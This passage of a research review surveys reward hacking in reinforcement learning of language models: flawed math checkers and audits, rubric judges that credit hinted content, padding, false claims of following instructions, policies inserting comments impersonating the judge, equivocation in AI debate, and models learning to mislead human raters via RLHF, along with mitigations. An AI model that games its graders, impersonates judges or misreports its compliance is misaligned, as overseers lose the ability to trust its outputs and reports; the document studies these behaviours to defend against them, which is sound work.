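Rare outputs are also more likely to appear in training than in an audit. Each training step in Huang and colleagues' experiments used 8,192 answers, slightly more than the whole set they had used to test the checkers. An output too rare to appear in that set could therefore come up many times in 450 steps, and training would make it more likely each time it earned reward.

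A checker's errors can also increase without any exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17 percent of a strong model's. They think audits on fixed outputs may similarly understate the errors of checkers that have reference answers, but note that nobody has measured this directly during training. Accuracy on a fixed sample is still somewhat useful as a guide. In one study they describe, judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92 percent or more improved it.

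Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that the obvious remedy, repeating the audit on the policy's latest outputs, can mislead when a task has two requirements and a checker tests only one. In their example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an answer had to be correct and appear in a box. The format checker tested only for the box, but the audit measured how well its scores predicted success on the whole task.

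The audit used the probability that the checker gives a random success a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Let $q$ be the share of failures that are in the right format but have the wrong answer. A perfect format checker ranks every unboxed failure below a success, but ties on the boxed ones, so its audit score is

$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

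Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 percent, and $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96. Even a perfect format checker's score would therefore have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The real checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still classified unboxed failures with 99.5 percent accuracy. The policy had almost stopped making the mistake the checker was meant to detect, so the audit contained few examples of it.

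A developer who mistook the low score for a fault might retrain the checker on the new outputs. Those outputs contain few formatting errors, so the checker could lose the ability to recognize them. In an experiment with electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a checker on recent outputs, labeled only by overall success, made it worse at its own task in every comparison. Keeping examples of the old failures in the training data prevented this.

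Their result concerns checkers for one part of a task, but the same gap can affect an audit of a math checker. As long as a policy makes honest attempts, its latest outputs contain almost no meaningless answers, so a developer can't use them to learn whether the checker would accept such answers. The developer has to add meaningless answers to the audit on purpose, including kinds the policy has not yet produced.

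## Rubric judges that credit what was only hinted

A math checker can compare an answer with a reference, but a request for medical advice has no single correct answer. For such tasks, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge, usually another language model, answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that got a yes:

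$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some rubrics also list faults, and a response then earns the weight by avoiding the fault. Training proceeds as with any other reward, usually with GRPO.

### One sentence, two verdicts

Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks about back pain, and one criterion is "Tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and to get a blood test of kidney function." The response reads, "It would be sensible to stop the ibuprofen and keep an eye on your kidneys."

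A strict judge answers no because the sentence doesn't mention a blood test, while a charitable judge answers yes because a blood test is the usual way to monitor the kidneys. The charitable judge therefore gives the hint the same credit as the full advice, even though a patient could also take the phrase to mean watching for swollen ankles and might never book a test.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with unclear limits. "Keep an eye on" is vague. A policy that learned to prefer vague phrases would exploit the judge's charitable reading without stating anything false.

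### Training with a weak and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much undeserved credit a policy collects during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its verdicts didn't affect training.

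Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both fields. In almost 20 percent of all its science verdicts, GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion as met when the panel did not.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They defined

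$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credits were for criteria that no panel member thought the response had met. This share started at about the same level and rose by a similar amount for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

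The rate can rise without the policy getting better at exploiting the judge. Once real improvement slows, mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new ones, even if their number doesn't grow. Real improvement did slow in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. But Mahmoud and colleagues also report that the training produced more errors over time, so the slowdown isn't the whole explanation.

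Training with the weak judge still improved the policy somewhat. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then fell to 0.28 by step 450. With the strong judge, it ended at 0.32.

The panel is also only a substitute for human experts. The researchers compared the models with experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". The panel members and GPT-OSS-120B all scored between 79 and 81, so some of the credits that count as exploitation of the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B. That gap, measured on a fixed set of older responses, was a poor predictor of how differently the two judges would perform in training.

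### Three kinds of charity

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, about seven times as many under the weak judge as under the strong one. For each wrong credit, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then described in one sentence what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted these descriptions into three kinds. The examples below illustrate them using the ibuprofen criterion.

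| Kind of charity | Share of wrong credits | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a partly met criterion | 36.0% | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Stop the ibuprofen and keep an eye on your kidneys." |
| Accepting a loose match of topic | 29.4% | "Painkillers and regular tests both matter in kidney disease." |

The most common single fault, at 32.9 percent, was to overlook one of several required parts. This happened even though the grading prompt told the judges to accept a criterion only if the response met all of it. (The prompt made an exception for lists of examples after words like "such as".)

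Only some of these errors involve choosing a favorable reading. "Stop taking ibuprofen" doesn't recommend a test under any reading, so a judge that accepts it has missed an omission. Even within the second kind, in about half of the cases the response made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification. Strictly speaking, the judge credited a hint only when it inferred a claim that the response never made, and those cases were 17.9 percent of all the undeserved credit.

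### When the rubric leaves out the faults

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing responses to 500 prompts from the medical policy trained under the strong judge and from the original model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

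On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy higher for completeness (5.6 against 4.6) but lower for factual correctness (4.0 against 4.9) and much lower for conciseness (2.8 against 5.7). Its average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Such a rubric works much like the recall-only reward in the access-control experiments, which did not penalize irrelevant features.

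The size of the reversal depends partly on the researchers' instructions for judging without a rubric, which said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate response. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where faults carry 22.5 percent of the weight. There the average overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the majority of the judges preferred the original model in 57 percent of the comparisons without a tie.

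### Vaguer responses or longer ones?

The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. If the policies had learned to hint, wrong credits for implied content should have become a larger share of the total. The stable mix suggests that the policies gave the judges more of the same kind of material to misjudge. This isn't conclusive, since vaguer writing could also increase all three kinds of error together.

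The appendices of Mahmoud and colleagues contain better evidence, because they show which criteria the policy learned to meet. Over training, the share of criteria met rose from 35 to 58 percent for those that only ask for a topic, from 28 to 46 percent for those that ask for a list of named items, and from 21 to 34 percent for those that ask for a specific statement. Each is a relative increase of about 60 to 70 percent. A policy that had learned only to touch on topics would have improved much less on specific statements. Responses also made more factual claims as training went on, including more false ones, whereas vague writing would tend to contain fewer checkable claims.

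But these figures come from the run with the strong judge, which credited fewer hints. Under the weak judge, medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the strong judge, but the paper doesn't report how many claims those responses made.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what a rubric judge gives credit for by editing an untrained model's responses to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

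| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Mention only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the last three effects are too small to matter. This judge gave no reward for vague references to a topic, some for named items, and about three times as much for real content.

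Training on this reward made the policy's responses four times as long and raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether a response makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

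*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that judges could reward vagueness. In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether that varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

To measure how often judges credit content that is only hinted at, the researchers took 1,000 training responses that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a chosen criterion, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still judged the criterion met in 82.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1 and 95.0 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content lowered acceptance by only 11 points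 more than removing general statements.

This seems to contradict the finding that mentioning a topic earns nothing, but the experiments used different judges and started from different responses. Fan and Yoon selected criteria that a judge had already accepted, which favors criteria that are easy to satisfy, and the edited responses kept all their surrounding text. The other experiment added a mention to ordinary responses. The deletion test also measures what judges accept, not what policies write. Fan and Yoon found that credit for missing content persisted throughout training, but they don't report that it grew.

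Some policies learned to write text with little content. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. On science questions, every late response from the ordinary training run reached the length limit.

Other policies learned to claim that they had followed the instructions. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts responses that end with a summary or self-assessment. A policy trained on one published rubric reward, Rubric-ARM, ended 133 of 541 responses this way, and 56 of those claimed to have followed the instructions. The untrained model ended 10 responses this way, and one made that claim. The Rubric-ARM policy also failed 63 percent of the instructions about capital letters. A policy trained on another reward, Rubric-RM, ended only 17 responses with a summary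 or self-assessment, so the behavior depends on the reward.

The evidence that models learn to add content, name items and use templates is much stronger than the evidence that they learn to hint. A study could settle whether training with the weak judge teaches hinting by counting specific and vague statements in responses to the same prompts before and after training.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

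Ordinary training runs can't easily show why a policy exploits one weakness and ignores another, because a judge has many at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a test environment in which they add a known bias to the reward. One judge scores the response normally. A second checks for a particular feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 if the feature is present:

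$$R = R_{\text{normal}} + 0.5\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on HealthBench, using a grader biased toward one of four features in each run: certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias.

To explain the timing, they compared the odds that successful and unsuccessful responses had the feature during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

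| Task | Favored feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

On both tasks, the more often a feature occurred in good responses, the sooner the policy exploited it. Training that rewards good responses also reinforces the features that accompany them, so such a feature becomes more common before its own bonus has much effect. The evidence is limited to six runs, and chance would produce this order on both tasks one time in 36. The ratio also ignores how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover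 the bonus.

Once exploitation began, it spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the favored words every time but produced the required format in only 66 percent of attempts, and exploitation of the format bias spread most slowly. The size of the bonus made almost no difference to the speed.

None of the four biases involved giving credit for hints, so the experiment is evidence about learned vagueness only by analogy. Good medical responses usually name many relevant conditions, drugs and tests, so a policy should easily learn to name more of them. Vague phrases probably accompany success less often, though nobody has measured how often they do. That would explain why the trained policies wrote longer responses rather than vaguer ones.

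### Better judges and better-timed stopping

The simplest remedy is a stronger judge. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed low, and overall quality, as rated by judges without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But a stronger judge costs substantially more to run, and it can't penalize faults that the rubric omits.

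A developer can also require evidence for each credit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that judges gave high scores to responses that only claimed to be correct. Its revised prompt for regrading requires the judge to quote supporting text for every content criterion it accepts. Fan and Yoon use a similar check as a training reward. Their judge scores whether the response fulfills the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it, and the reward uses the lowest score. A response that only hints at the required content therefore gets a low score.

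With this and several other changes, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 after ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant without these checks, reached 13.3. Each result comes from a single run.

If the judge's errors grow during training, it also helps to know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and let it write ten responses to each question. Then they calculate how probable the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in its prompt:

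$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell(\text{response} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{response} \mid \text{question and rubric})\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log probability per token. The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. Those responses are a useful target, since even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when it could read the rubric, about twice what the weak judge's training achieved without it.

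In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, while the training reward kept rising. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping training at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 points below the best, on a scale of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below when stopping at the peak of the training reward. Using the gap therefore helps slightly, but not with faults that the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

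Wang and colleagues offer another way to detect exploitation, using an AI agent that compares early and late responses in the training logs. The agent recognized exploitation in all six CHERRL runs and estimated its start to within 20 steps on average.

### Dropping and grouping criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the same judge and rubric but vary which criteria count toward the reward. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of a prompt's criteria at each training step, so a template that satisfies one generic criterion earns credit only some of the time. The rewards for all 16 responses to a prompt use the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

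They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to separate test questions. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of test criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

| Training | Best Claude score | Average, steps 400–600 | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
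| Medicine, about 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, about 50% dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the best scores, and wrong acceptances remained common. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than dropout did late in training.

The gains in medicine are also uncertain. The 4-billion-parameter model's reported medical score was 26.2 with 50 percent dropout and 23.2 with the full rubric, but a second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from one run.

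Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens random dropout. One rubric on an elbow injury in children has separate criteria for explaining how loose ligaments contribute to the risk and for including the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Block Dropout therefore removes similar criteria together. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' comparisons, it raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs without Block Dropout, and the stronger one scored higher than either run with it.

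Grouping criteria can also limit padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a reward that gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Just naming an item then no longer earns credit, because the response usually fails other criteria in the group. With the original wording of the criteria, this reward raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. A version that also lists conditions under which a group fails reached 36.8. Making responses 42 percent shorter raised the score only to 27.1. All of these policies scored well below the untrained model's 54.1, because adding more groups of content still increased the reward.

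### Attacking the rubric before training

A rubric can still be missing criteria, however the existing ones are counted. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for these gaps before training. In their system, RubricArmor, one model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric until the response no longer gets full marks. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

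In one of their examples, the rubric asks only for the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location. Another revision instead tightens an existing criterion that a charitable judge could accept too easily. The first rubric had left a definition so loose that a wrong explanation passed, and the revised one spells it out.

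The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly gave the better response the higher score 70.1 percent of the time, counting ties as half. After the attacks and repairs, the figure was 77.1 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for the best rival method. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a response, accuracy was 71.7 percent. On one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so longer checklists don't explain the improvement.

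Policies trained with these rubrics had the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, often by a small margin. On one general benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 78.7, versus 78.0 for the best rival. The researchers didn't measure wrongly awarded credit during training, so the evidence about exploitation is still indirect. The method also depends on a judge to recognize the defects, and it can repair only those that its attacker finds.

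## Ambiguous claims in debates before a judge

A rubric judge can give credit for something a response only implies, but it decides on each criterion separately. The steps of an argument depend on one another, so the most favorable readings of two steps may conflict. A debater can exploit this by equivocating, which means using a word in whichever sense suits the step under discussion. Researchers ran into this problem while testing debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges.

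### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two copies of a model answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters will narrow it down to one small point that the judge can check.

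The paper illustrates this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below some large number $x$, and how many of them are below $x/2$. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every number belongs to exactly one half.

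Ordinary language is rarely exact. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what went wrong. One person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another had to defend a worse answer, and a judge who found the subject confusing had up to ten minutes to decide between them. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time. No language model took part, so the experiments show what a person can do when told to mislead, not what a model learns from training.

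In the early debates, the dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then introduced stricter rules, which required each debater to support a claim with two to four smaller claims, in at most 250 characters. The debate moved on to one disputed claim, then to a smaller claim within it, and the judge's decision on the last claim decided the whole debate. These rules made evasion harder, but they separated claims from their context, which made ambiguity a bigger problem.

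### Five primes below ten

In a simplified version of one of the team's examples, a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each count is right if it includes 5 (2, 3 and 5 in the first, 5 and 7 in the second), but adding them counts 5 twice, and the real total is four.

The argument also has an unstated third step, that the two counts add up to the total. The table shows which steps are true under each meaning of "between".

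| "Between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5 | Two primes between 5 and 10 | The counts add up to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | true | true | false, 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end | true | false, only 7 | true |
| Only the lower end | false, only 2 and 3 | true | true |
| Neither end | false, only 2 and 3 | false, only 7 | false, 5 is missing |

Every column contains a "true", so a judge who reads each step charitably accepts all three. Every row contains a "false", so no single meaning makes the whole argument work. If $s_k(i)$ is 1 when step $k$ is true under reading $i$ and 0 otherwise, the two ways of judging are

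$$\min_k \max_i s_k(i) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_i \min_k s_k(i) = 0.$$

The first picks the most favorable reading separately for each step. The second picks one reading for the whole argument and checks every step under it. Both are lenient, but only the first accepts the false total. Comparing the steps in pairs wouldn't expose the false total, because any two steps are true together under some reading.

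Requiring debaters to keep to one reading throughout also works better than punishing ambiguity. An honest debater might say that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and one between 5 and 10, which makes four. This argument passes because every step is true if "between" includes only the upper end. A judge who required every step to be true under every reading would reject it. Barnes and colleagues make the same point about their debates, where honest debaters inevitably said ambiguous things too.

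The physics debates contained less obvious cases. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. But "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. The debater used the first meaning when the opponent disputed the increase and the second when the opponent disputed the spill.

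### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues accept that the opponent can ask what "the iceberg" means, and that this works when a word has two meanings and there is room for the question. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" is ambiguous in several ways at once. For example, it may or may not include the air, and it may refer to the volume under water or to the effect of the weight. If the debaters can't settle all of these ambiguities in the space the judge will read, the dishonest debater can always wait to see which step the opponent attacks and then choose one of the remaining meanings.

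Cross-examination removes that advantage. A debater asks about one of the opponent's earlier statements in at most 200 characters, and a copy of the opponent from the moment it made the statement answers. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't fit its answer to the step now under attack. This exchange happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads it only if a debater quotes it.

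In the team's example about primes, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy replies that it means more than 5 and at most 10. This makes the claim that there are two primes false, so the honest debater attacks it. If the copy had included both ends, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

Choosing a meaning at random doesn't help the dishonest debater. The rules allow the opponent to put the same question to about ten copies of the debater and show the judge any of the answers. If each copy chose one meaning with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, ten answers would include both meanings 97 percent of the time, and the opponent could quote the contradictory answers.

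*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains that such copies are easy to produce with a language model, by querying the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. In the idealized theory, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also lets debate settle a much larger class of problems. These include problems whose full solution would be exponentially long, because the judge can check small parts of the solution while the copies' answers keep the rest fixed.

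An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows the value of early commitment, though it involved no ambiguous words. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a network that had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels. One program argued for the true digit and the other tried to make the judge prefer a wrong one. In one version the liar had to name its digit before the first move, and in the other it won if the judge ended up preferring any wrong digit. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9 percent of games when the liar had to commit and 74.4 percent when it didn't. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 59.7 percent. The programs searched through possible moves and had not learned to debate, but the comparison isolates the effect of making the liar commit early.

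### Limits and objections

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practice debates, but they give no success rates. They expected that a dishonest strategy might still defeat it, probably through evasion. If a copy of the debater refuses to say whether a claim is true, the opponent can quote the refusal, and the debater then shouldn't be able to rely on that claim. This only works if the judge recognizes the refusal as evasive.

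The researchers were also unsure how the method would behave in training. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with each other but the opponent can't predict their answers. Since the opponent is a copy of the same model, anything that helps the copies agree also helps the opponent predict their answers. The researchers suspected that this game has no stable solution.

People can't be copied, so the researchers designed a substitute with two teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, then answers the same question. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. The researchers had not tested this version.

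A reader objected in the comments that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge. Another called this a fatal flaw and proposed yes-or-no questions, with Alice winning only if Bob and his partner disagree. The reply was that Bob and his partner could agree to always say yes. Alice could then word her question so that a yes helps her case, but she might also win unfairly by asking a question so obscure that two honest partners would answer it differently.

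Another comment questioned the assumption that each debater knows what the other knows, since even identical copies might each focus on their own side of the argument. The suggested solution was to give both debaters access to the same internal computations as well as the same weights, which Irving and colleagues had also proposed.

Some questions are themselves ambiguous. "Are viruses alive?", one reader's example, may have no right answer until someone defines "alive". Letting debaters declare a tie would help with questions like this, but not when a person has to choose between two actions and the dispute is over what "right" means.

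A precise argument can also be too long for either debater to check. Suppose the dishonest debater's count of some large collection is 8 too high, and neither side can count it exactly. The dishonest debater spreads the error evenly, so the count for each half is about 4 too high, and the honest debater can't tell which half to attack. Each further split halves the remaining error. After ten splits, the chance that the last piece still contains a mistake is under 1 percent, so the judge will probably find nothing wrong. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater never changes the meaning of a word. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can use such arguments to reduce its opponent to random guessing.

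*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) identifies a further limit in a form of debate with cross-examination, where one side reports probabilities for each step of a computation. The other side can dispute a report, but loses if the error is within a set tolerance. A debater can therefore shift many reports slightly and still win. Holland and colleagues prove that these shifts can reveal information about an unrelated question, and that the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Even when the verdict is correct, the debater can still choose which acceptable statements to make.

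### Training on human approval

The comments also raised a more basic worry, that debate might train models to convince people of anything, true or not. An early experiment without debate showed that training on approval can do this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns to predict human ratings and the language model then trains against it. One 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with ratings of such arguments and once with general ratings of chatbot responses. A second model of the same size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

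The researchers then gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students up to ten minutes to judge each program. The false-positive rates cover problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
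| Questions, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Actual correctness barely improved. Rewarding correctness instead of approval did improve it, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the approval rewards caused the damage.

Examples from Wen and colleagues suggest that training made some arguments less equivocal, though the study didn't measure ambiguity. Before training, the model might defend one answer at the start and the other at the end, which people easily noticed. Afterward it argued more consistently for the wrong answer, with invented evidence or selective quotations. The task also left little room for a vague conclusion, because the model had to choose one of two answers.

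### Debate as a training method

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tests whether an opponent reduces such exploitation when the judge is a model. One policy, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems as Alice and to criticize Alice's solutions as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If $r$ is the share of votes for Alice, she earned $r$ and Bob earned $1-r$. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers used the reference answers to measure accuracy, but not as a reward in either method.

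Without Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, such as a verdict that her logic was sound. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments when training was 30 percent complete. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable, and Alice didn't develop the same tricks.

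Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. A model trained directly on the reference answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploitation, but it less easily explains the higher peak.

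Adding an opponent wasn't enough. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think exploitation of the judge is the default outcome without some such restriction. In a similar study that they describe, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to the other study's easier problems.

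Debate was more necessary when the judge was weaker. With a judge that couldn't reason before voting, letting Alice reply to Bob nearly restored the accuracy reached with the standard judge. But Alice and Bob also learned to use capital letters and bold text for emphasis, and Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution.

Kenton and colleagues didn't measure equivocation either, and their debates had no cross-examination. They noticed that Bob learned to exploit ambiguity in the questions, for instance by objecting that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. This rarely won a majority of the votes, but it sometimes won a few. A few votes were enough for Bob to learn the tactic because he earned $1-r$ even when Alice was right. An objection that won one vote in eight earned him 0.125, while a concession that gave Alice every vote earned him nothing. Bob often conceded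 early in training but rarely did later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

Bob objects by reading someone else's words unfavorably, whereas the dishonest debaters at OpenAI read their own words favorably. To find out whether training also teaches debaters to do the latter, researchers could ask a trained debater to define a term twice, once with the later debate in its context and once without, and count how often the definition changes to suit the argument.

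## Which wrongly accepted answers a model learns to give

Policies trained against math checkers and rubric judges learned to exploit some of the graders' errors but not others. To find out why, some researchers have added a single error to an otherwise exact checker, and others have worked out mathematically when a rewarded wrong answer should become more common during training.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

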